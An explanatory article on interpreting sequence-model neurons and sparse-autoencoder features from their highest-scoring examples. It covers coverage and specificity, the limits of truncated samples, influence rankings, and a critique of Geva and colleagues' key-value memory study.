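# What the highest-scoring training examples show about a sequence model, and when training data represents the inputs it will meet in use

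## How a model is read through its highest-scoring training examples

A sequence model is a computer program that reads an ordered series of symbols, such as the words of a sentence, and computes numbers or further symbols from it. Large language models, the best-known kind, predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Training produces the rules by which such a model works by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a large body of text. Because nobody writes these rules, the people who build a model don't know in any detail what it has learned and have to find out afterwards.

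One common way to study a model is to have it compute a number, or score, for each of many training texts, sort the texts by that score, and read the ones at the top. If the top twenty all concern cooking, the reader concludes that the score has something to do with cooking. The method takes little effort and requires no mathematics from the reader. It is harder to tell how far the conclusion holds beyond those twenty texts, and whether it holds for the texts the model will receive in use.

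### Neurons, features and activations

The score is most often the activation of a single neuron, a measure of how strongly the neuron responds to an input. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the result as its activation. In many networks, it replaces a negative result with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and incoming numbers of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The weights are fixed after training, so the activation then depends only on the input.

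Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A suspected cause is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons. A network can do this by giving each feature a direction, meaning its own weighted combination of many neurons.

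A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering those directions. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of neuron activations at one position in the text, b is a constant, d₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁(x) is that feature's activation. Training penalises large values of f, so most features are zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. Neurons, SAE features and directions all have an activation for every input, so "unit" can refer to any of them.

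A unit's weights are hard to interpret directly because a weight such as 0.34 or −0.02 means something only if the number it multiplies does. That number comes from other neurons, which take their inputs from still others, and only the bottom layer works directly on words. Some methods partly get around this. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each feature's direction by the table of weights that turns a model's internal activity into next-token predictions, which gives a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features gave a coherent list ("freezer", "ice", "chilled"), though the share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set after inspecting examples. They also looked for the input tokens that switch a feature on. In Meta's Llama 3.1, this worked well in the earliest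 layers but found almost nothing after the first third of the model.

Language models may eventually do better at interpreting models. Willison (2026) reports that Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab found that frontier models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, can interpret and even modify a model's raw weights written out as text. For now, though, the usual method, which Liu and Deng call dominant, is to look at which inputs activate a unit strongly.

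### From a text collection to a description

In an invented example, a researcher studies one neuron by running five sentences through a model. These sentences are the probing corpus, which may or may not be the data the model trained on. For the first sentence, "The recipe needs two cups of flour", the researcher records the neuron's activation at each word: 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 6.2, 0.9, 0. The sentence's score is the largest activation, 6.2, at "cups". The researcher scores the other four sentences the same way, then ranks all five by score.

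| Sentence | Word at the peak | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe needs two cups of flour. | cups | 6.2 |
| She stirred in three spoons of sugar. | spoons | 5.8 |
| He waited four hours for the doctor. | hours | 3.1 |
| The train left at nine. | none | 0 |
| Rain fell on the empty street. | none | 0 |

Next the researcher chooses a number k and keeps the k sentences with the highest scores, which are called the top examples. A person or a language model then looks for what these sentences share and writes a description, which is a statement of what makes the unit respond. With k = 2, the obvious description is "kitchen measures". With k = 3, that no longer fits, and a careful reader might write "a unit of measure that follows a number".

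Two fractions measure how good a description is. Coverage is the share of the inputs activating the unit that fit the description. Specificity is the share of the inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. "Kitchen measures" has a coverage of two thirds, because the sentence about the doctor activates the neuron and doesn't fit, and a specificity of 100%. A looser description, "numbers", covers all three activating sentences but has a specificity of only three quarters, since the train sentence contains a number and leaves the neuron at zero. (The vocabulary varies between authors. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what is here coverage, and "sensitivity" for the other fraction.)

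Most current language models process text from left to right. In the first sentence of the table, the activation at "cups" therefore depends only on the prefix, the part of the sequence the model has already processed, which is "The recipe needs two cups". "Flour" comes later and cannot have contributed to the 6.2, but a person who sees the whole sentence will find it hard not to count it as evidence for a kitchen neuron.

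Real runs follow the same steps on a larger scale. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early Google language model. They gave each sentence one score per neuron and had people read the top ten from each collection. OpenAI's 2023 procedure ran 50,000 texts through the model and gave the top 20 to a second language model, which wrote the description, according to the summary in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). On Neuronpedia, a public website for looking inside models, the page for one Gemma 2 feature lists a probing corpus of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The passages come from an open copy of the Pile, a public text collection, not from the data Google used to train Gemma 2.

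The description of a unit depends on the instructions given to the model that writes it. One of Neuronpedia's standard methods supplies the strongest token and the 24 tokens around the peak, and requires a concise answer. Typical results are "exclamation mark" and "opinions, preferences, evaluations". The prompt in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes some of the lowest-activating documents as well as the highest, and calls for an explanation that is specific without excluding most of the examples. The low-activating documents help distinguish a property of the unit from a theme that runs through the whole corpus.

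### Activation, probability and influence

People rank examples by activation or by one of two other scores, depending on the question they want to answer. Ranking by activation shows what triggers a unit.

A ranking by output probability shows what the model predicts confidently. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the log-probability of a whole text is the sum over its tokens:

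log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so ranking texts by the raw sum tends to favour short ones, even when the model predicts each token equally well. The bottom of the ranking is useful too. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which engineers pick out the training examples to which a model wrongly gives low probability and retrain it with more weight on them.

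Estimated influence is about training itself. It ranks training examples by how much each one shaped a particular output. The ideal measurement would delete one example, retrain the model and see what changed, which is hopelessly expensive when there are millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, z is the training example, q is the output in question and L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss on z. H describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse corrects for some combinations of weights moving more easily than others. A high value means that removing z would make the model worse at q. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Elhage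 and colleagues (2023) found an approximation fast enough for models of up to 52 billion parameters (another word for weights).

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the long-held assumption that high-influence examples contain the relevant content. They took a property, such as the grammar that makes "The boy hurt himself" correct and "The boy hurt herself" wrong, and separated the training sentences with that property from the rest. They trained one model on everything and another without those sentences, to check that the property was learned from them. Then they checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property itself, and the kind of relevance varied with the property, the model size and the approximation method. The influence formula also assumes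 that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that it rarely has.

The rankings can differ widely. In the invented corpus, "Rain fell on the empty street" leaves the neuron at zero, yet it could well be the sentence that the model predicts most confidently. Most of the evidence on what top examples show concerns activation, and it does not necessarily apply to the other two scores.

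### From image networks to public browsers

The practice began with images. According to Feucht and Bau, Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009 to understand a neuron through the input that maximises its activation. He made that input by adjusting an image step by step until the activation stopped rising. The alternative is to search a collection of real images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took a sample of feature maps, the image network's counterpart of neurons, and showed the nine images that produced the strongest responses in each. They also reconstructed which parts of each image had caused the response. The nine images for one feature map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

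In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues formalised the method as finding the image x in a collection that maximises ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer and eᵢ picks out neuron i. When they replaced eᵢ with a random direction, the top images resembled one another about as much as before. A theme shared by a neuron's top images is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is special.

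Both groups searched mainly through images that the network had not trained on. The term "training examples" is used loosely for top examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, defines dataset examples as training data that highly activates a feature, but much published work uses whatever large collection is available.

Work on text came later, and for some years there was little of it. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023), a survey of neuron-level work on transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models), found only seven relevant papers from 2018 to 2022. In one of them, a 2020 study of feed-forward keys, people read the top training examples. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the work, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons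 in a version of GPT-2. SAEs then multiplied the number of units to describe. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia now offers a search over 50 million features and other directions, in models from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and shows top activations for each. For many units, the only description anyone has given is a short phrase on such a page.

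### Two inferences

Drawing a claim about a deployed model from its top examples takes two inferences. The first is from the top examples to the model's behaviour on all its training data. Twenty texts out of 50,000 are 0.04% of the corpus, and they are its most extreme cases. Such cases can be unrepresentative. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic made up 98% of the tokens where the feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% where it was barely active. Szegedy and colleagues had already cautioned that inspecting top images does not explain how a network behaves on its other inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations* that evaluations of descriptions also become unreliable when they use only the highest-activating inputs. If the probing corpus is not the training data, the first inference must also account for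 how the two differ.

The second inference is from the training data to the inputs the model will meet in use. The training distribution is the mix of inputs the training data came from, and the deployment distribution is the mix the model receives in use. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. The inference is safest when the training data is representative of deployment inputs, meaning that each kind of input appears about as often as it does in use. That depends on how the data was gathered, who uses the model, and what they use it for. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on text unlike the text they were based on, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism.

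Either inference can fail while the other holds. Suppose the invented model's training data consists mostly of recipes, so the first inference succeeds: "kitchen measures" correctly describes nearly every training sentence that activates the neuron. If a pharmacy then uses the model to answer questions about doses, the neuron may respond mostly to phrases like "two tablets" and "five drops". The second inference would then fail, because the description would be wrong for almost all the text that activates the neuron there.

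## What the top of a ranking can show, in theory

Using the top examples to draw conclusions about the rest of the training data is a sampling problem. Someone who reads the k highest-scoring passages sees only those above some threshold t, and learns nothing directly about the others. Elementary probability shows how much a reader can infer from such a sample, which is less than a page of twenty similar passages suggests.

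### A sample from above a threshold

Let p(x) be the frequency of passage x in the probing corpus and s(x) its score. The top examples then come from the distribution

p(x | s > t) = p(x) / P(s > t) where s(x) > t, and 0 everywhere else.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this a truncated distribution in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. If every top example shows some concept A, that is good evidence that P(A | s > t) is close to 1. The reader usually wants a different quantity, either the coverage of the description "A", which is P(A | s > 0), or its specificity, which is P(s > 0 | A).

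Coverage splits into a part above the threshold and a part below it:

P(A | s > 0) = w · P(A | s > t) + (1 − w) · P(A | 0 < s ≤ t)

Here w is the share of activating passages that score above t. The top examples give the first term, but the probability in the second term could be anything from 0 to 1. If 20 top examples all show A and 20,200 passages activate the unit, w is about 0.001, so coverage is between 0.1% and 100%.

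Specificity is even further out of reach. By Bayes' rule,

P(s > 0 | A) = P(A | s > 0) · P(s > 0) / P(A),

and P(A), the frequency of the concept in the whole corpus, depends partly on passages that leave the unit at zero. Even a reader who went through every activating passage couldn't work it out. So "most high scorers contain A" implies neither that most activating passages contain A nor that most passages with A activate the unit.

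### A unit with two meanings

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 passages, and a unit responds strongly to concept A and weakly to concept B. The totals below use the midpoint of each range.

| Passages | Number | Activation | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating, with A | 200 | 8 to 10 | 1,800 |
| Activating, with B | 20,000 | 2 to 4 | 60,000 |
| Not activating | 979,800 | 0 | 0 |

The top 20 passages all show A, and so would the top 200, but A accounts for about 1% of the activating passages (200 of 20,200) and 3% of the total activation (1,800 of 61,800). The specificity of "A" depends on how many passages in the corpus contain A, which the table doesn't give. It is 100% if the 200 passages are the only ones that contain A, and 2% if another 9,800 contain A and leave the unit at zero. The top 20 would be the same in both cases.

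Reading activating passages at random doesn't solve the problem by itself. There is about an 82% chance that twenty random draws from the 20,200 would all show B, and the reader would then miss the concept that drives the unit hardest. It works better to read a few passages from each band of activation and count how many passages each band holds.

The result also depends on corpus size, because a fixed k sets a higher score threshold in a larger corpus. A random sample of 10,000 of these passages would contain about two A passages and 200 B passages, so the top 20 would mostly be B passages.

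Zhou and colleagues object to the sharp cutoff. They argue that for a rare feature, many of the inputs that pass a threshold barely pass it, so a small change in the threshold can swap many of the examples and change what the feature seems to mean. They propose giving every input a weight proportional to exp(β · s(x)), where β sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If each A passage scores 9 and each B passage 3, then β = 1 gives A 54% of the weight, B 13% and the silent passages 33%. At β = 2, A has over 99%. Zhou and colleagues prove that on a finite collection, the weight concentrates on the highest scorers as β grows. This method avoids the jump at the threshold, but someone still has to choose β, which determines how far up the ranking to look.

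### Precision and recall can swap places

Researchers often call coverage and specificity "precision" and "recall", but they disagree on which is which. In classifier testing, precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Which term applies to coverage therefore depends on what is treated as the classifier. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the description to predict whether the unit activates, so coverage is recall. For researchers who use a unit to detect a concept, coverage is precision and specificity is recall. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, keep the terms that Bricken and colleagues used.

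| Usage | P(A given active), coverage | P(active given A), specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Description predicts unit (Oikarinen and colleagues) | recall | precision |
| Unit detects concept | precision | recall |
| Templeton and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |

The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), comes out the same under either of the first two conventions.

Coverage alone can't reveal that a description is too broad. In the five-sentence kitchen corpus, only the train sentence, which left the neuron at zero, showed that "numbers" was too loose. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on real units in vision and language models. They took each unit's correct concept and added the label to random other inputs until about twice as many carried it, and coverage did not fall for any unit.

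Overly broad descriptions can pass automatic tests for the same reason. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" fits those examples and earned a high score under OpenAI's 2023 method, though it wrongly predicts a response to every other use of the word.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from the top

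Counting passages treats weak and strong activations alike. A reasonable objection is that a strong activation should change the model's output more. Templeton and colleagues make a similar argument. They report that their features fit their descriptions best at high activations, and find this encouraging because the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how a unit's impact is spread over its inputs. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the classifier's answers changed on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. They defined a neuron's impact on photograph x as

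I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔLoss(x)) / 2

ΔAcc(x) is the difference the neuron makes to whether the network classifies x correctly, as a fraction of all its correct classifications. ΔLoss(x) is the difference it makes to the loss on x, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive I(x) means that the neuron helps. "Top impact" is then the share of the neuron's total impact that comes from the fraction r of photographs with the highest activation:

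TI(r) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top fraction r) / (sum of |I(x)| over all photographs)

If all photographs mattered equally, TI(r) would equal r. Oikarinen and Weng found these averages:

| Photographs, highest activation first | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
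| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Templeton and colleagues' intuition holds for individual photographs. The top 15 have nearly nine times the impact of 15 average photographs, and the advantage is greater in later layers. Together, though, they account for about 0.25% of what the neuron does. MILAN, a well-known automatic method for describing neurons, uses exactly those 15.

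These percentages probably don't carry over to SAE features. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing where it is already zero, so all of its impact comes from the inputs that activate it, often a small minority. The measure also adds up absolute values, so tiny helpful and harmful changes accumulate over thousands of photographs. But even when impact is concentrated in few inputs, the top 20 can account for little of it. If impact were proportional to activation in the invented corpus, the top 20 passages would account for only about 0.3% of the total impact, even though that is around 160 times their share of the passages.

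### The argument for reading the top

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for relying on high scores. It starts with a concept that people have labelled, such as the parts of a photograph that show a car, and finds a direction in a transformer's internal space that responds to it. Each token (a patch of the image or a piece of a word) has an activation along that direction. Most of these activations are poor evidence that the concept is present. On one image collection, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside the concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens outside it. The very highest activations were much more reliable, and most images containing the concept had at least one.

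Goldberg and colleagues trace this to attention, the operation through which each token in a transformer takes in information from others. They consider a part of the attention mechanism that both looks for the concept's direction and writes its result back along it. Token i then changes from one layer to the next as follows:

new sᵢ = sᵢ + a · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(g · sᵢ · sⱼ)

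The constants a and g are positive, and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each token i. A token with a high activation puts most of its weight on other tokens with high activations, so it receives a bigger boost.

If 97 tokens in a 99-token sequence have activation 0, one has 1 and one has 2, a single step with a = g = 1 moves these values to 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the lower two values grows from 1 to 1.13, and the gap between the upper two from 1 to 1.57. Goldberg and colleagues prove that every gap grows and that, when the attention-weighted activations have a long upper tail, gaps grow faster towards the top. After many steps, attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the strong ones become relatively similar again, but real models have too few layers to get that far. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain where the initial asymmetry comes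 from.

They then built a detector that reports a concept whenever any token passes a threshold. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, its F1 score was 0.83, against 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. On a collection of texts labelled by emotion, it was 0.45 against 0.35. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5 to 10% of the activations inside the concept passed the threshold, because lower thresholds let in more noise than signal.

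This is good evidence that a high activation indicates the concept. It is much weaker evidence about what else the unit does, because the experiment starts with the concept and counts everything else as noise. In the invented corpus, a threshold of 5 makes the unit a detector of A with no false positives, but it excludes the 20,000 B passages as noise. That works for finding A, but it discards 99% of what the unit responds to.

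SAE features are an exception. Goldberg and colleagues found that detection with these features worked about equally well across the range of thresholds. They suggest that SAE training already suppresses weak responses, leaving less contrast between moderate activations and the strongest. The argument for using the very highest activations is therefore weakest for SAE features, which researchers now routinely describe from top examples.

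### When the meaning changes with the activation

Weak activations are not always noise, because the inputs that cause them can have something in common. Zhou and colleagues used a variant of an SAE to study a feature of DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They steered an image generator to produce pictures at increasing levels of the feature's activation. At low levels the pictures showed green, court-like surfaces with painted lines, and the ball was often faint or missing. At high levels every picture had a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. Somebody who saw only the high-activation pictures would label the feature "tennis ball" and miss its weaker response to court-like surfaces.

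That is one feature, chosen as an illustration, and the generator's training influences what appears in its pictures. But Oikarinen and Weng saw something similar in real photographs. They divided neurons' activations into eight equal bands and checked which ImageNet categories filled each one. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded to snow and skiing in its highest bands and to dogs in lower ones. Another responded to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different levels.

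Language models show a milder version of this. Templeton and colleagues studied four features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature, they had another model grade, from 0 to 3, how well about 1,000 texts that activated it matched its description. The texts that activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature most strongly essentially all referred to the bridge, while those that activated it more weakly included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to repair instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues picked these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so a typical feature's meaning may well change more as its activation weakens.

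What this drift means for a description depends on its cause. Templeton and colleagues leave several possibilities open, and the top examples look the same under all of them. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present, in which case "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right description at every activation level. The feature might respond most to central examples and less to related ideas. The SAE might have separated the model's features imperfectly. Or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations.

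Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to the whole range of activations. The invented unit's description would be roughly "9 × A + 3 × B". On ResNet-50, the weighted sums predicted activations about twice as well as the best existing descriptions, which focused on the highest activations.

### Outliers and repetition in influence rankings

A high position in a ranking by estimated influence doesn't necessarily mean that a training example has much to do with the output in question. Setting aside the curvature term H, the influence formula is the dot product of the example's gradient and the output's gradient, so it depends on their lengths as well as their alignment (the cosine of the angle between them). Suppose the output's gradient has length 1. A training example with a gradient of length 100 and an alignment of only 0.05 gets an influence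 of 5, which ranks it above an example with a gradient of length 4 and an alignment of 0.9, whose influence is 3.6.

Examples that a model predicts badly, such as mislabelled or unusual ones, tend to have large gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, cite a 2020 finding by Elnaz Barshan and colleagues that influence functions return the same few examples for many different outputs, and that these are often outliers or mislabelled. The top of the list can also be repetitive. In one case Schoenegger and Roth present, several of the highest-ranked training examples have almost the same prompt, so reading the second or third adds little.

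They test a selection by asking how well the gradients of the chosen examples, combined with non-negative weights that sum to 1, reproduce the gradient of the output:

selection relevance = (average squared length of the output's gradient) / (average squared error of the reproduction)

They report the score in decibels, where 0 means no better than guessing a gradient of zero. They fine-tuned three small language models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and selected ten training examples for each of 1,000 outputs. The ten most influential examples according to DataInf, an approximation of influence functions, scored −22.9 decibels. Ten random examples scored −2.6, the ten least influential scored −0.1, and ten chosen only for sharing words with the output scored +22.2.

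Part of the 23-decibel deficit reflects gradient length. Since the weights must sum to 1, the combination can't shrink long gradients to fit, and a set of very short gradients will score near 0 decibels whatever it contains. The deficit therefore doesn't show that people should read the least influential examples. The success of plain word overlap is more informative, since it shows that the training data contained examples closely related to the outputs and that the influence rankings did not put them on top.

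Schoenegger and Roth's remedy balances influence against how well a selection represents the other candidates. Starting from the 100 highest-ranked examples, it repeatedly adds the example j with the largest value of

(gain(j) + 1)^λ / cost(j)^(1 − λ)

Here gain(j) measures how much better the selection would represent the 100 candidates with j included, and cost(j) is lower for more influential examples. Setting λ = 0 reproduces the original ranking, and setting λ = 1 ignores influence within the 100. In the case with the repeated prompts, λ = 0.5 kept only one of them. Across the 1,000 outputs, the same setting raised the word-overlap selections from 22.2 to 30.0 decibels, but the DataInf selections only from −22.9 to −20.3, still far below random. The method removes repetition well enough, but it can't do much about outliers when they fill the 100 candidates.

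## Human readings of a language model's top training examples

Much published work takes its top examples from text other than the model's training data. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) searched the training data itself and had people read the highest-scoring examples. Their model had only 247 million parameters, but researchers still use their account of what a neuron does.

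### Keys, values and memory coefficients

In a transformer, attention alternates with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Leaving out constants, each feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the prefix at that layer. Each neuron i has two lists of weights, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer multiplies x with the key to get the neuron's activation mᵢ, then adds the value to its output in proportion to that activation. Geva and colleagues call mᵢ a memory coefficient and each key-value pair a memory. The terms come from an earlier network design, the neural memory, whose coefficients must add up to 1. The coefficients in a feed-forward layer don't have to, so one memory can be highly active without reducing the others.

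Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a particular pattern in the prefix and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next. In their illustration, a key responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value favours "while".

### What annotators found in the top 25

The model had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues picked 10 keys per layer at random, 160 in all, and computed each key's memory coefficient for every prefix of every training sentence. For example, "I love dogs" would get three scores, for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". The annotators saw only the prefixes, so later words could not mislead them the way "flour" might in the kitchen example.

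Graduate students in natural language processing then read the 25 highest-scoring prefixes for each key. They listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 and marked which prefixes contained it. They also labelled each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (such as a recurring topic).

| Layer | Annotator's description | One of the top 25 prefixes |
|---|---|---|
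| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" (shallow) | In German service, they were used as substitutes |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" (both) | Bombers flying missions to Rabaul and other Japanese bases |
| 13 | Ends with a time range (semantic) | Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until |
| 16 | TV shows (semantic) | From the original NBC daytime version, archived |

The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of these patterns. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 up.

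Geva and colleagues list all 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5. Twenty-one end in "press", and four concern the press or news. Three fit neither pattern. Two of those end in "switched", but the rule requires three prefixes for a pattern.

### Removing a token

The shallow and semantic labels depend on the annotators' judgement, so Geva and colleagues also ran a test that didn't need annotators. They took 1,600 random keys, 100 per layer, and the top 50 prefixes for each. They removed the first token, the last token or a random token from each prefix and measured how much the memory coefficient changed. Removing the last token had a larger effect than removing the first. The effect of removing the last token was smaller in the upper layers, which fits the idea that those keys depend less on the final word.

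The trend across layers is better evidence than the gap between the effects of deleting the first and last tokens. The model computes the coefficient at the end of the prefix, so deleting the last token, unlike deleting the first, also moves the measurement to a different word.

### Do the values match the keys?

Geva and colleagues calculated which tokens each value makes more likely, using the same multiplication that Liu and Deng later applied to SAE features. They then compared the token each value made most likely with the token that followed its key's top training example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens.

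That baseline is easy to beat, because "the" alone makes up several percent of ordinary English text. Values that all favoured "the" could reach a similar rate even if they were unrelated to their keys. Pairing each value with some other key's top example would have been a fairer comparison.

Some cases are more convincing. One value predicts "part", and "part" is the next word in 92% of its key's top 50 examples, such as "owing in large part". But this case comes from the 100 values with the most concentrated predictions, and for 54 of those 100, the predicted word wasn't the next word in any of the key's top 50 examples.

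### Missing controls

Only one person annotated each key, so nobody knows how often two annotators would have found the same patterns. Vijayakumar notes that such annotation is subjective and has no ground truth to check it against.

The study also had no control set of random prefixes. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern would be unlikely to turn up three times by chance. That is true of "ends with 'substitutes'", but not of a broad topic. Suppose 5% of all training prefixes concern sport. Then 25 random prefixes would include at least three about sport 13% of the time. With ten independent topics that common, at least one would reach three 74% of the time. The missing control therefore matters most in the upper layers, where the annotators mainly reported topics. (Bolukbasi and colleagues did include random sentences in their BERT study a few months later.)

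Eleven of the 25 prefixes for the "press" key contain "game", "player" or a related form, a theme that the annotator didn't list. The key may respond to games, or Wikipedia may use "press" a lot in articles about them. Comparing the 25 prefixes with random sentences that end in "press" would help to distinguish these explanations.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes a more controlled way to read neurons and applies it to a model of computer code. For a chosen concept, Wilam measures every neuron's response to inputs that contain the concept, inputs that contain the same word in another role, and ordinary text. For "press", the first two sets might be sentences about journalists and sentences about pushing buttons. Wilam then shuffles the labels on those two sets, repeats the calculation, and draws a conclusion only if the real result exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled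 results.

### How much lies below the top 25

Geva and colleagues first searched the training set because they assumed that memories store patterns from the examples the model trained on. For the second half of their study, they switched to the validation set, which is text held back from training, to see how the model behaves when it processes new text. This is the easiest case of the second inference, since the new text came from the same collection as the training text.

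In a sample of 4,000 validation prefixes, a typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, so the average memory is active on at least a tenth of prefixes. If the training text is similar, the average memory is active on roughly 10 million training prefixes or more, of which the annotators read 25. Some memories must be far more selective than this. But for an average one, the share w in the coverage formula is at most about 0.0000025, so the top 25 provide almost no information about coverage.

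### Many memories, one output

Even a perfect description of one memory would rarely reveal what its layer predicts. In every layer, the output's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual memory for at least 68% of the prefixes.

This can happen because the layer adds its memories' outputs. Suppose one active memory gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" 4, while another gives "bird" 5 and "dog" 4. "Dog" has the highest total, 8, although neither memory ranks it first. In the minority of cases where at least one memory had the same top token as the layer, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens 43% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual memories may store very common patterns whole.

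The same thing happens between layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual, which carries the model's prediction so far. This usually left the leading prediction unchanged. When the prediction did change, it rarely became the token the feed-forward layer favoured. More often it became a third token, as with "dog" in the example.

Memories can also duplicate one another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons that jointly produce a behaviour labelled "an + vowel". The researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers and measured how far the model's predictions diverged from normal, with 0 meaning no change. The divergence was 4.56 with all six neurons switched off too, 0.68 with one particular neuron kept on, 0.07 with a second added, and 0.06 with all six on. Switching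 off only that first neuron of the six made hardly any difference. Someone who read its top examples might therefore describe the neuron correctly but be wrong to think that the behaviour depends on it.

### Later tests of the key-value account

The best support for the shallow patterns comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), which didn't rely on top examples. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis recorded which neurons were active across more than 5 million tokens in Meta's OPT models. They looked for neurons that respond to between one and five particular tokens, with both coverage and specificity of at least 95%. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of these token detectors.

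But over 80% of these detectors' values pointed away from the tokens that activated the neuron, an effect Geva and colleagues had not described. For example, one neuron that responds to "school" promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" and suppresses "school". Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the text is about, and argued that these don't fit the key-value account at all.

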